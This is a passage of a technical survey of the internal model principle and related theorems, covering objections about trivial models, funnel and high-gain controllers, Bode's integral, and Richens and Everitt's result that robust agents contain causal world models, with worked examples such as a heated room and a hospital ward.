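Thobani argues that the theorem's definition of a model is so broad that it includes systems with no model in any ordinary sense. In his first example, the exosystem is the ground under a bicycle's front wheel, the controller is the suspension spring and the plant is the frame. The good states are those with level ground. He stipulates that each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until a change falls below 0.1, after which the ground is flat. For example, a rise of 0.8 is followed by rises of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then by level ground.

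The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, which determines the spring's length, so each height corresponds to one length. On level ground the length stays constant, so its next value depends only on its current one. The theorem's premises therefore hold, and the spring counts as a model of the terrain.

Thobani objects that the spring doesn't use the correspondence to predict anything. A person couldn't use the spring to simulate the terrain ahead either, because all its information comes from the ground moment by moment.

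The example satisfies the regulation premise rather trivially, because the ground levels off by itself and a rigid fork would regulate just as well. Once the system has settled, the only law of motion the spring could copy is that flat ground stays flat. As with the trailer, something outside the spring drives it at every moment.

Thobani considers amending the theorem to require that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller in good states, which would exclude the spring. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle as proof that brains need models haven't checked whether brains are insulated in this way, and that some systems that meet the stricter condition still aren't models.

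### The rock and the two clocks

Thobani's second reply needs only an object that contains a clock and a lasting trace of the exosystem's initial state, which together determine the exosystem's present state. He then groups the object's states by the exosystem state they correspond to, so that the groups match the exosystem's states one-to-one.

His example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed for good. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as the clock. Harwood's retelling has one wave an hour and reduces the clock to whether the number of hours is even or odd:

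| Rock's location | Wave at even hours | Wave at odd hours |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | high | low |
| Seabed | low | high |

The rock has four states and the waves have two, so the match is one-to-one only after someone groups the two rock states that go with each kind of wave. Thobani says that nobody could use the rock in his example to predict waves, because its clock never repeats, so each group would contain infinitely many states. In Harwood's version each group contains two, and a visitor with a Geiger counter could predict the waves quite well. The remaining objection is that the rock doesn't use the information.

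The rock clearly satisfies the autonomy premise, since no later wave touches it. It satisfies the regulation premise only because the example sets no target, so every state counts as good and any system would regulate. But it fails internal stability as Wonham states it, which requires the system to return to its matched states from every starting point. If a child carries the rock from the beach to the seabed, the grouping will give the wrong wave from then on. Thobani's paraphrase of this premise leaves out the requirement to return, and Harwood's statement of the theorem requires only that the system stay in a set of good states once it is there.

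Harwood also gives the example of two working clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their states match perfectly, but if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the other keeps running as before. He concludes that the theorem's notion of a model is purely correlational, while an agent's world model should change when the world does. The requirement to return excludes this example too, because if the clocks ever disagree, they will disagree from then on. But a radio signal that reset the Aberystwyth clock whenever the two disagreed would make it respond to the Brighton clock, though it would still run by itself while they agreed.

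All of these examples satisfy detectability, but they differ on the other premises. The last column uses the stricter, causal reading of autonomy.

| Example | Returns to matched states from every start? | Has a target it could miss? | Runs by itself when on target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Trailer | yes | yes | no |
| Bicycle spring | yes | yes, but the ground does the work | no |
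| Rock | no | no | yes |
| Two separate clocks | no | yes | yes |
| Clock with radio link | yes | yes | yes |

The ring agent and the radio-linked clock pass every test, and it seems reasonable to call both of them models, if modest ones. The triviality objection is therefore strongest against loose statements of the theorem, though some trivial system might still pass the strict version.

Thobani's own remedy is to define a model more strictly, as something that gives usable predictions about the target system. He argues that mappings between two systems are easy to find, and that one counts as a model only if a controller can use it to succeed at a task. He also considers requiring that a model be able to run offline, but thinks complete independence from outside signals may be too much to require. The ring agent meets his definition, since its rule predicts the target's next square and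 the agent goes there. The radio-linked clock may not, because nothing has to act on the time it shows. None of the theorem's premises refers to use, so even a strict version of the theorem can't establish that a controller uses its model.

### Obstacles to using it as a selection theorem

Harwood studied the theorem hoping to adapt it to show that any system that steers the world towards a goal must contain a world model. Besides the lack of causal updating, he found several obstacles that remain even in a clean case like the ring.

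One is the assumption of autonomy. A capable agent may keep correcting itself from observations even while everything is going well. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller must do this if there is noise and the target includes a margin of error, because it has to react to the noise to stay within the margin. Harwood considers treating small errors as zero, but doubts that this would work for every system, because the neglected errors could grow in a chaotic one.

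The theorem also concerns only good states, although the main thing an optimiser does is get from bad states to good ones. It requires the ring agent to have a rule that matches the target's motion once the two are together, but it doesn't require the agent to have any information about where the target is while the agent waits.

Randomness is also a problem, because if a coin toss decided whether the target moved, no deterministic agent running by itself could be sure of staying with it. The theorem also doesn't require the "controller" to affect the exosystem or the plant, since the rule α lumps all influences together. The clock in Aberystwyth, for example, affects neither.

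Harwood concludes that the theorem's premises are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour. Wonham leaves learning and adaptation as open questions. Theorems about agents that must reach many goals do include randomness and action.

### Treating controller states as beliefs

Baltieri and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with fewer premises. They find it hard to justify the assumption that each exosystem state goes with exactly one joint state. Even a blinking status light on the controller would violate it, unless the light blinked in sync with the exosystem. Without this assumption, they still prove that the autonomous controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. The model is a simplified copy, in which many states of the system may share one controller state.

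They then use the copy in reverse, to infer from the agent's state what state the target could be in. Suppose the target on the ring carries a lamp that is on at every other step. When the agent is on square 3, the target must be there too, with the lamp either on or off. These two possibilities make up the agent's belief, which at the next step becomes "square 4, lamp on or off". A Bayesian filter revises beliefs about a hidden, changing state as observations come in. Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs like the agent's always update as a Bayesian filter would, if the filter lists possibilities instead of giving them probabilities.

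This result connects control theorists' models with those of cognitive scientists, but the resulting filter is poor. It ignores its observations, so the belief at square 4 is the same whether or not the agent has seen the lamp. Its beliefs also never overlap. A detective who narrows two suspects down to one moves between overlapping beliefs, so such a model can't describe learning from a clue. The result also keeps the autonomy premise, and its model is a map that a theorist draws between two descriptions. That map need not correspond to any mechanism in the controller.

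Virgo and colleagues do not assume autonomy, which removes Harwood's objection about it. In their theorem the agent acts and senses at every step, it may see only part of its environment, and a sensor reading can rule out possibilities. The theorem also holds in reverse. If an observer can assign an agent beliefs that update consistently and imply that its goal is always met, the agent is a good regulator.

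The drawback is the dependence on an observer, which also lets a doorstop count as having a model. Virgo and colleagues also require less of a regulator, because the system need not return to its good states after a disturbance. Two unconnected clocks that start together therefore qualify, and an observer can credit each with a correct and constantly changing belief about the other. Their proof covers only deterministic systems, and they say that extending it to random ones is not obvious.

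### A robot that is never surprised

*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) begins with prediction instead of regulation. Its robot has an internal state that changes as it issues motor commands. A surprise occurs if two series of commands lead to the same internal state but different sensor readings. If every joint state of robot and environment can be reached from every other, the robot is free of surprises exactly when its internal states mirror the environment in this sense: internal and external states form linked pairs, each pair has a single sensor reading, and every command leads from one linked pair to another.

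One of their examples has four squares in a row. The robot can move left or right, and its sensor shows green on the leftmost square and white on the other three. The robot needs four internal states, which copy the layout of the row, even though its sensor shows only two colors. The second and third squares both show white, but a move left leads to green from the second and to white from the third, so they need separate internal states. The third and fourth squares also need separate states, because two moves left lead to green from the third and to white from the fourth.

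Weinstein and colleagues prove that a single distinctive reading can be enough in general, provided that every position is reachable and moves don't merge positions in certain ways. For example, a robot arm with three joints that turn in one-degree steps could feel a click in one position and nothing anywhere else. If it predicted the click perfectly, using as few internal states as possible, those states would form an exact copy of its space of positions, including the limits set by obstacles. With no obstacles, there would be about 47 million states.

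This model is richer than the one in the abstract theorem because it covers the effects of every command in every state. The premise is also strong, since it requires perfect prediction after any series of commands, whether or not the prediction matters for a task. The result also depends on requiring few internal states. Without that requirement, a robot could avoid surprise by storing every command it had ever issued, since no two series would lead to the same internal state, but its record would not be a map. Conant and Ashby's theorem similarly depends on simplicity. Weinstein and colleagues call their assumption unrealistic and the resulting similarity too strong for most applications. They suggest studying agents that minimise surprise only where it bears on their goals.

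### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for Wonham's theorem with four premises.

1. *What varies?* Only the starting state of the system. The rules of the exosystem, controller and plant stay fixed.
2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* An error signal may reach the controller while the state is bad. In good states it needs no outside information.
3. *How much error still counts as success?* None, once the system has settled.
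4. *What must the model describe?* It must reproduce the exosystem's dynamics while regulation is perfect. It need not describe bad states or the effects of actions.
5. *Where does the model sit?* It sits in the controller's states and the rule that links them, but the theorem doesn't show that the controller uses it.

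## Controllers that keep errors small without an internal model

The internal model principle can guide a theory of learned systems only if part of it still holds when a small error counts as success. For linear systems, a short calculation shows that a controller can meet any fixed error tolerance above zero without an internal model, provided that nothing limits how strongly it can react. Real controllers have such limits, so a weaker need for a model remains.

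### The gain that a tolerance requires

Let P and C be the transfer functions of the plant and the controller. The plant's output is PC times the error e, and the error is the target r minus the output. So e = r − PCe, which gives

e = r / (1 + PC).

For a target that oscillates at frequency ω, we evaluate P and C at s = iω, and the loop gain is |PC|. An error of 1% requires |1 + PC| to be 100, so the loop gain must be about 100. An error of 0.1% requires a loop gain of about 1,000. Zero error requires an infinite loop gain, which a controller can supply only if it has a pole at s = iω. This pole is the internal model, so an internal model is the limiting case of a large loop gain.

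In the heated room, where P = 1/(s + 1), raising the proportional controller's gain k from 9 to 141 cuts the error in following sin t from 0.14 to 0.01, even though the controller contains no oscillator.

The controller doesn't need the target's frequency either. With k = 1,200, the error stays below 1% at every frequency from 0 to 10, even if the heat leak a drifts to 1.1 and the heater's strength b falls to 0.9. Choosing k requires only an upper limit on the frequency. A fixed controller with no model of the exosystem can therefore handle unannounced changes to the plant, as structural stability requires, so the necessity result fails for any error tolerance above zero.

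### Funnel control

Choosing k = 1,200 still took some knowledge of the room. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) surveys methods that adjust the gain automatically. The earliest method sets dk/dt = e², so the gain rises for as long as any error remains. If nothing disturbs the plant, the error goes to zero and the gain levels off.

With a persistent disturbance, the gain can grow without bound. In one of the survey's examples, the plant is dx/dt = u + d, the target is zero and the disturbance d approaches 3. The error shrinks as (1 + t)^(−1/3), while the gain grows as 3(1 + t)^(1/3) − 3. The gain is 27 when the error reaches 0.1 and 297 when it reaches 0.01. The controller has to keep sending a command near −3 in response to an ever smaller error, so the gain must keep growing. An integrator would store the −3 and keep sending it even at zero error.

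The simplest remedy is to stop raising the gain whenever the error is within a chosen tolerance λ. The gain then levels off, and the error approaches the band from −λ to λ. This works for any bounded target with a bounded rate of change, and any positive λ. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan contrast this approach with earlier exact methods, which needed an internal model and so restricted the targets a controller could follow.

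Funnel control, which Ilchmann, Ryan and Sangwin introduced in 2002, also limits the error along the way. The designer draws a boundary 1/φ(t) that the error must never cross, usually wide at first and narrower later. In the simplest case, the controller sends u = ke with

k = φ / (1 − (φe)²).

If the boundary is constant at 0.1, then φ = 10. The gain is 10 when the error is zero, about 53 when the error is 0.09 and about 500 when it is 0.099. As the error nears the boundary, the growing gain pushes the error back. In the heated room with a target of 1, the error settles at 0.060. After the window opens, it settles at 0.063, still well inside the boundary.

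The gain depends only on the present time and the present error, so this controller stores nothing and can't contain a copy of any system's dynamics. If the error starts inside the funnel, it still stays inside for all time, at some distance from the boundary, and the command remains bounded. The same controller works for every plant in a large class, including nonlinear ones and some that involve heat flow or fluids.

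The designer has to know some structural facts about the plant, including its relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between the command and the output (one for the room). The designer also has to know that the plant's hidden internal dynamics are stable. If the relative degree is higher than one, the basic controller also needs the output's derivatives. But the designer doesn't need to know the plant's parameters. The designer doesn't even need to know whether the heater is wired backwards if they use a variant of the controller whose gain swings between positive and negative values until it settles on the right sign.

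### A funnel that narrows to zero

Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan acknowledge that this performance might seem to contradict the internal model principle. If φ is bounded, the funnel always keeps some width. Tracking is then only approximate, so the principle doesn't apply.

An unbounded φ is a harder case, because the funnel narrows to zero and the error goes to zero with it, even though the controller has no internal model. They answer that a *good* regulator should withstand small disturbances and modelling errors. With an unbounded φ, some disturbances of arbitrarily small total energy can push the error out of the funnel, so they consider this case of limited practical use.

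A funnel that narrows to zero is impractical, as a calculation for the room shows. If the boundary is 1/(1 + t) and the target is 1, the error eventually follows about 0.62/(1 + t) and the gain about 1.62(1 + t). After 1,000 units of time the gain is over 1,600 and still growing. Once the funnel is narrower than the sensor's accuracy, measurement noise alone can put the reading outside it. The controller relies on infinite gain to reach zero error, as a controller with a pole does, but its gain grows without limit over time at all frequencies instead of being infinite at a single frequency.

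This answer relies on a broader kind of robustness than structural stability. The narrowing funnel still works after the plant's parameters change. Francis and Wonham's theorem doesn't apply to it because the controller is nonlinear and varies with time. A theorem about trained networks, which are also nonlinear, would have to rule out such a controller in some other way, for instance by limiting the gain.

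### What a large gain costs

In *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models*, Berger, Hackl and Trenn (2023) put an internal model back into a funnel controller because a large gain amplifies measurement noise. An ordinary funnel controller lets the error come close to the funnel's boundary, where the gain becomes very large. Narrowing the funnel makes the amplification worse.

In the room, a proportional controller with k = 141 turns fast sensor noise of amplitude 0.01 into heater commands of amplitude 1.41, as large as the command needed to make the room follow sin t. The controller with an oscillator has a proportional gain of 9, so it turns the same noise into commands of amplitude about 0.09, and it has no long-run error.

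The actuator's maximum output also limits the gain. If the room starts one unit below its target, the controller with k = 141 sends a command of 141, although holding the room at a target of 1 takes a command of only 1. A heater with a maximum output of 10 can't deliver 141. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan note that funnel control assumes no limits on the input.

Delay is even more restrictive. If each command takes effect 0.1 units of time late, the loop with the proportional controller becomes unstable when k exceeds about 16, so no proportional controller can follow sin t with an error below about 8%. The controller with the oscillator remains stable under this delay and still brings the error to zero. A controller that reproduces a regular signal can act without waiting for an error, but feedback can replace such a model only if corrections arrive soon enough.

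### Bode's integral and the width of the band

A designer might hope to get around these limits by shaping the gain cleverly. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a constraint on all such attempts. Let S = 1/(1 + PC), the factor by which the loop shrinks or enlarges an error at each frequency. If the loop is stable, neither the plant nor the controller is unstable by itself, and the loop gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

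∫₀^∞ ln |S(iω)| dω = 0.

Reducing the error in one range of frequencies (where ln |S| is negative) therefore increases it in another. With k = 9 and a delay of 0.1, for example, a target that fluctuates at frequency 14 produces an error almost 2.5 times as large as the target itself, which is worse than leaving the heater off.

The integral alone doesn't force a controller to concentrate its gain, since it could spread a slight enlargement over an endless range of high frequencies. It does so when combined with a limit on bandwidth. Suppose that the loop has practically no effect above some frequency Ω, and that the designer will not let any error grow by more than a factor M. If the controller shrinks errors to a fraction ε over a band of width B, the integral requires

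B ln(1/ε) ≤ (Ω − B) ln M.

With M = 2, a tolerance of 1% allows a band of at most 13% of Ω, and a tolerance of 0.01% allows at most 7%. As ε goes to zero, so does B. Zero error at a single frequency remains possible, because ln |S| goes to minus infinity there slowly enough for its integral to stay finite. Bode's integral supports the idea that limited resources create pressure towards a model, since a designer who can protect only a narrow band has to know which frequencies the signal occupies. The pressure grows slowly, though, because the band depends on the logarithm of the tolerance.

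The theorem does not apply to the idealised room without delay, because its loop gain falls off too slowly with frequency. In that room, a larger k reduces the error at every frequency. The earlier success of high gain depended on this idealisation.

### A funnel controller with an internal model

Berger, Hackl and Trenn place the internal model between the funnel controller and the plant. Their method covers linear plants and targets from a known family, such as constants, ramps and sine waves of given frequencies. The model contains one copy of the family's dynamics for each output, as in Francis and Wonham's theorem. They prove that the error stays inside a funnel whose width does not shrink to zero, and that the error itself goes to zero if one constant gain in the controller is large enough. They don't say how large this gain must be for an unknown plant, and they leave a method for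 setting it automatically to later work.

Berger, Hackl and Trenn simulated an unstable plant with the target 2 + sin(10πt), for which an internal model needs an integrator and an oscillator. Funnel controllers with and without the model both kept the error inside a funnel that narrowed to about 0.2, so meeting that tolerance did not require a model. The error and the gain kept oscillating without the model, whereas adding it brought the error to zero and made the gain oscillate less. They conclude that the version with a model is less sensitive to noise because the error stays further from the funnel's boundary, but they have not yet proved this.

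### When no finite model gives zero error

Exact regulation of a nonlinear plant may be impossible even with an internal model. *"Class-Type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation* (Bin and Marconi, 2020) reports a conjecture that no finite-dimensional controller (one that stores finitely many numbers) can achieve exact regulation for general, uncertain nonlinear systems.

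Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021) made the issue precise in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*. In their framework, a designer specifies which property the system should have in the long run and which changes to the plant count as small. The property might be zero error, an error below ε, or an error with no component at certain frequencies. A controller is robust if the property holds under every sufficiently small change, so the same controller can be robust for one property but not for another.

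Within this framework they proved that zero error is sometimes impossible, using the plant dx/dt = sin t + u with a target of zero. An oscillator of frequency 1 gives zero error here, even after any small linear change. But if the disturbance reaches the plant through a slightly nonlinear function, that function can add small amounts of sin 2t, cos 2t, sin 3t and so on, and the controller has to reproduce the resulting mixture to hold the error at zero. A mixture of N harmonics and a constant has 2N + 1 independent coefficients, and a smooth controller that stores too few numbers can't generate all the possible mixtures. Since arbitrarily small changes can involve any number of harmonics, no finite number of stored numbers is enough.

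The proof covers only smooth controllers, so it doesn't exclude controllers that switch abruptly or have infinite-dimensional memory. It also uses a broad definition of a small change, which requires only that the plant's equations stay continuous and close to the original ones. Exact results still hold in special cases. For example, an integrator still removes the error caused by a small constant disturbance after small nonlinear changes to a suitably stable plant.

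Properties weaker than zero error are also more robust. If a controller contains oscillators at certain frequencies, and the loop remains stable and settles into a suitable periodic motion, the error has no component at those frequencies, even after nonlinear changes. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2022) aim for this property instead of zero error, which they describe as ideal but fragile. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi likewise conclude that anyone who wants robustness in an uncertain nonlinear setting should aim for approximate regulation.

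### How accuracy depends on tolerance

*Regulation without calibration* (2025) uses "calibration" to mean the exact match between signal and model that exact regulation requires. According to the paper, this requirement is reasonable for constant signals or a few known frequencies but seems at odds with complex and variable environments, such as those in neurophysiology. If a controller has limited gain and a tolerance above zero, the match can be looser, and for the heated room we can calculate how much looser.

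The table is for the target sin t. The second column gives the gain that a purely proportional controller needs. The other two columns are for the controller with a proportional gain of 9 and an oscillator. One shows how far the oscillator's frequency may differ from the target's, and the other shows how much amplitude a correctly tuned oscillator may lose per cycle when it runs freely.

| Tolerance | Gain needed without a model | Allowed error in frequency | Allowed loss per cycle |
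|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 141 | about 3% | about 19% |
| 0.1% | 1,414 | about 0.3% | about 2% |
| 0.01% | 14,142 | about 0.03% | about 0.2% |
| 0 | no finite gain is enough | 0 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 1%, an oscillator that loses almost a fifth of its amplitude each cycle is good enough. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance then requires either ten times the gain or a model about ten times as accurate. These figures apply to one controller design. A more elaborate filter could widen the range of allowed frequencies, within the limit set by Bode's integral.

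Bin and Marconi derive a similar trade-off for a class of nonlinear plants. Their internal model stores a signal and its successive derivatives, and a function ψ predicts how the last of these will change. A separate part of the controller adjusts ψ to fit the data. From the controller's equations it follows that

regulation error = prediction error / gain factor.

A controller can therefore reduce its error by predicting better or by reacting more strongly. For example, if the gain factor can't exceed 50, a regulation error below 0.01 requires a prediction error below 0.5. A regulation error of zero requires a perfect prediction, whatever the gain. The equation holds only for controllers built in this way, so it doesn't show that every successful controller contains a predictor.

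*Approximate Regulation for Nonlinear Systems in Presence of Periodic Disturbances* (Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, 2015) shows that, for small periodic disturbances, a designer can make the average squared error as small as desired by adding harmonics to the internal model. Each harmonic takes two more stored quantities per regulated output, so a smaller tolerance can require a larger model in this design. The result shows that a large enough model is sufficient, but not that a controller needs one.

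A necessity result for approximate regulation would have to show that keeping the error small requires a model. Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias seek such a result for biological systems in *An approximate internal model principle*. They still require a system to detect changes in its input, but no longer require it to adapt perfectly.

Learned systems always have some error, so a useful theorem about them has to state how accurate the model must be for each level of error tolerated. A theorem that applies only at zero error leaves open whether a network with an error of 1% needs a good model, a poor one or none. The theorem also has to limit something besides the error, because otherwise a system may keep its error small without a model, for example by using high gain. For a trained policy, the limit could be on reaction time, the precision of its observations or the size of its actions. Theorems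 about agents express the tolerance as regret, and the same two requirements apply to their bounds.

### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for high-gain and funnel controllers.

1. *What varies?* The plant may be any member of a class that the designer knows only by its structure. The target may be any bounded signal with a bounded rate of change, or with further bounded derivatives if the relative degree is higher.
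2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* No. The controller works from the error and, for some plants, the output's derivatives.
3. *How much error still counts as success?* Any fixed amount above zero, which the designer chooses in advance.
4. *What must the model describe?* Nothing, if the gain has no limit. With limited gain or bandwidth, the controller may have to match the signal's frequencies, more closely as the tolerance shrinks.
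5. *Where does the model sit?* A basic funnel controller has none. In Berger, Hackl and Trenn's version, it sits between the funnel controller and the plant.

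## Agents that must adapt when told how their environment has changed

High gain can replace a model only if the controller can react to its own errors, and an agent that makes a single decision never gets that chance. Richens and Everitt (2024) study such agents in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. The agent is told how its environment has changed and then makes its decision. They prove that if the agent chooses well across a large enough set of changes, an observer who can consult its policies can reconstruct the causes and probabilities in the environment. The proof also covers imperfect agents, but the reconstruction becomes less accurate as regret rises.

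### Interventions and mixtures

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It predicts the result of an *intervention*, a change made from outside. The intervention do(X = 0) sets X to 0 regardless of its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Two networks can fit the same observations but predict different results for an intervention. For example, people with disease X may be more likely to have disease Y. Curing X will make Y less likely if X causes Y, but will not affect Y if Y causes X.

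Richens and Everitt use *local* interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables. Examples include setting a variable to a fixed value, adding 2 to it, or swapping true and false. An intervention that made one variable depend on another could create a causal loop, and ruling that out would require already knowing the arrows. A *mixture* performs one of several interventions at random, with stated probabilities.

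The task also has a decision and a utility, which depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The agent returns a policy for each mixture σ, and that policy's regret under σ must not exceed δ. Richens and Everitt call this map from mixtures to policies a policy oracle.

They make two assumptions about the task:

- *The decision doesn't affect the environment.* It may affect only the utility. Classifying an image qualifies, but heating a room or opening a drawer doesn't. Richens and Everitt say that this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.
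- *The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities.* This excludes cases like the deep cellar, where leaving the heater off is right in all weathers and an agent can be robust without knowing anything.

Even then, the results hold only for "almost all" environments, meaning the exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space. In one exception, X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, and the utility is the sum of Y and the decision. Changing X then never changes the expected utility, so it has no effect on the agent's policies.

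### The three theorems

1. Given an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, one can identify the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly.
2. If the policies have regret of at most δ, one can identify an approximate model. Its probabilities are wrong by at most γ(δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.
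3. Conversely, anyone with a model whose probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε can find policies whose regret grows linearly with ε. This works for any utility function of the same variables.

For these tasks, then, an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret. Together, the theorems also imply that an agent's policies for one goal, under all shifts, contain enough information to work out the best policies for every other goal.

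The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Medical records might show that X and Y often occur together, which is consistent with X causing Y or Y causing X. No learning method trained only on those records could guarantee good decisions both after a cure for X and after a cure for Y. It would need further assumptions, or some data from wards where the cure had been used.

### How a switch in the decision gives a probability

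In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor decides whether to prescribe pain relief to patients who may have two diseases, X and Y, that nobody can observe directly. Suppose that withholding the drug always scores 0 and that the drug's net benefit is as follows.

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | −2 | 3 |
| With X | 1 | 4 |

The doctor sees no symptoms and relies only on the observer's reports of what has happened on the ward. The observer knows the table and wants to find p, the probability that a patient has Y after a treatment has removed X.

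1. The observer announces do(X = 0). The drug's expected benefit is now 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. The doctor withholds it, which shows only that p is no more than 0.4.
2. The observer looks for an intervention that would reverse the decision. If every patient had Y and not X, the benefit would be 3 and the doctor would prescribe.
3. The observer announces a mixture, with probability q of the first intervention and 1 − q of the second. The expected benefit is q(5p − 2) + 3(1 − q).
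4. The observer tries different values of q. The doctor prescribes when q is below 0.75 and withholds the drug when q is above it. At 0.75 the two options must be equally good, so 0.75(5p − 2) + 0.75 = 0, which gives p = 0.2.

Under do(X = 1), the drug helps regardless of the probability of Y, so the observer mixes this intervention with one that removes both diseases. The doctor now switches at q = 5/12, which means that a patient with X also has Y with probability 0.6. Since forcing X to be present raises the probability of Y from 0.2 to 0.6, X must be a cause of Y. If the observer swaps the roles of the two diseases and finds that X has probability 0.3 whether Y is forced to be present or absent, the model is complete. It has an arrow from X to Y, and 18% of patients on an untreated ward have both diseases.

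The observer learned all this from a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to prescribe. No hospital would deliberately give its patients a disease, but the theorem assumes that the doctor would also choose well on a ward where this had been done.

In a larger network, the observer works backwards from the utility. Once the observer knows the probabilities for a variable that affects the utility directly, the same method gives the probabilities for that variable's causes. At each step, the observer holds every variable that is not on the path at a fixed value, so that only one unknown remains.

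An imperfect doctor may switch a little early or late. If regret can be as high as 0.1, a switch at 0.75 shows only that p lies between 0.17 and 0.23, and a switch at 5/12 puts the other probability between 0.52 and 0.68. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still conclude that X causes Y. If regret is at most 0.01, the uncertainty about p is ten times smaller. If it can be as high as 1, p could be anything up to 0.47 and the other probability could be anything, so the recovered graph would have no arrow from X to Y.

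*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post that goes through the argument line by line, finds three further conditions that the second theorem needs but Richens and Everitt don't state. The imperfect agent's choices must not be random. Its regret must be low for each observation it might make, not just on average. Its switching points must be slightly shifted versions of the correct ones, with no erratic behaviour in between.

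Only the condition about randomness is necessary for the ward. The doctor makes no observations, and Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point from the share of randomly chosen values of q at which the doctor prescribes. Erratic choices close to the switch can't push that share outside the bounds. But their algorithm counts a mixture only if the doctor would certainly prescribe, so it would fail for a doctor who errs once in a thousand decisions. Counting the more frequent choice instead would fix this but double the regret in the error bounds.

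### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments like the ward, each with two hidden binary variables and a binary decision. They chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow at random. The simulated agent calculated the best decision, but picked at random if both decisions satisfied the regret bound.

When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments. Guessing the arrow's direction would be right in half. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than in proportion to regret.

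This is encouraging for agents that generalise only moderately well. However, the simulated agent was a formula with some noise added, and the networks had only two variables. The experiment checks the recovery procedure and doesn't show that training produces agents that meet the premise.

### Comparison with structural stability

Structural stability requires one fixed controller to work for every nearby plant, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent may produce a different policy for each shift. Their agent resembles the heated room's precomputed controller, reset after each change by the rule N = a/b. Richens and Everitt count the whole map from shifts to policies as the agent, so the agent contains rules of this kind, which are facts about the environment.

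This helps explain why the two theorems require such different models. A linear regulator that copes with unannounced changes has to reproduce the exosystem but doesn't need a model of the plant, because feedback makes up for its absence. An agent that responds to announced changes without feedback has to work out the consequences of each one, so it needs to know how the environment works.

Francis and Wonham require the controller to cope only with small changes to the plant, whereas Richens and Everitt require the agent to cope with changes of any size to every variable, alone and in combination. With ten binary variables, there are 1,024 ways to fix all their values, not counting mixtures of these interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

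In return, their theorem, unlike the internal model principle, still holds when some error is allowed. An agent with small regret has a slightly inaccurate model, and the size of the inaccuracy can be calculated.

### How much the description gives away

One could object that an agent that can use a description of any shift already has much of the model. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* raises a version of this objection. Real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the world, whereas the policy oracle learns of each intervention through a channel outside the causal graph.

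The announcements supply the list of variables and their possible values, because the doctor needs a concept of X to respond to "a treatment has removed X". They don't supply the arrows or the probabilities, because local interventions don't refer to either, so the 0.2 and 0.6 in the example have to come from the doctor.

A stronger form of the objection is that the premise just restates the conclusion. Richens and Everitt came close to conceding this in a later paper with two colleagues, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). In a footnote, they describe assuming low regret under interventions as "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with", and warn that using such an assumption to establish a world model risks circular reasoning. They therefore start from an agent that can reach many goals in one fixed environment.

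Calling the 2024 theorem circular seems too harsh, since it is far from obvious that yes-or-no decisions about one drug should determine the whole causal graph. But the equivalence makes the premise as hard to check as the conclusion. Nobody could confirm that a real system has low regret under every mixture of interventions without already having a good model of its environment.

Richens and Everitt reply that announced shifts are the easier case. An agent that does well without a description of the shift could also accept one and ignore it, so the theorem would apply to that agent too. Adapting to unannounced shifts therefore requires at least the knowledge needed to adapt to announced ones.

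The logic is sound, but in some tasks no agent can do well without the description. If the doctor on the ward hears nothing and sees nothing, the decision has to be the same after every shift. Always prescribing costs 2 when nobody is ill, and never prescribing costs 4 when everybody has both diseases. The best compromise is to prescribe with probability 2/3, which still leaves a worst-case regret of 4/3. The theorem holds for unannounced doctors with lower regret than that, but only because there aren't any. The problem is general, because Richens and Everitt's set of shifts includes hiding the agent's observations. (*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* also disputes their claim that hiding observations counts as a local intervention.)

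The reply is stronger for an agent that works out the shift for itself, for instance from a few cases in the new environment, and then acts on its conclusion. Richens and Everitt point out that their theorem covers such an agent if its final policies have low regret. The agent must then contain the causal model and have some way to tell which shift has happened.

### A model that the agent may not store

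Suppose that the doctor has memorised a list of rules, such as "prescribe if q is below 0.75". The list doesn't include the fact that X causes Y, yet an observer who knows the drug's benefits can convert each threshold into a probability. Richens and Everitt mean only this when they call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* argues that "world model" is a misleading term, since the theorem doesn't show that the agent consults the reconstructed model, or any other, when it decides. The post compares the theorem to others that derive a utility function from someone's bets without showing that the person has one in mind.

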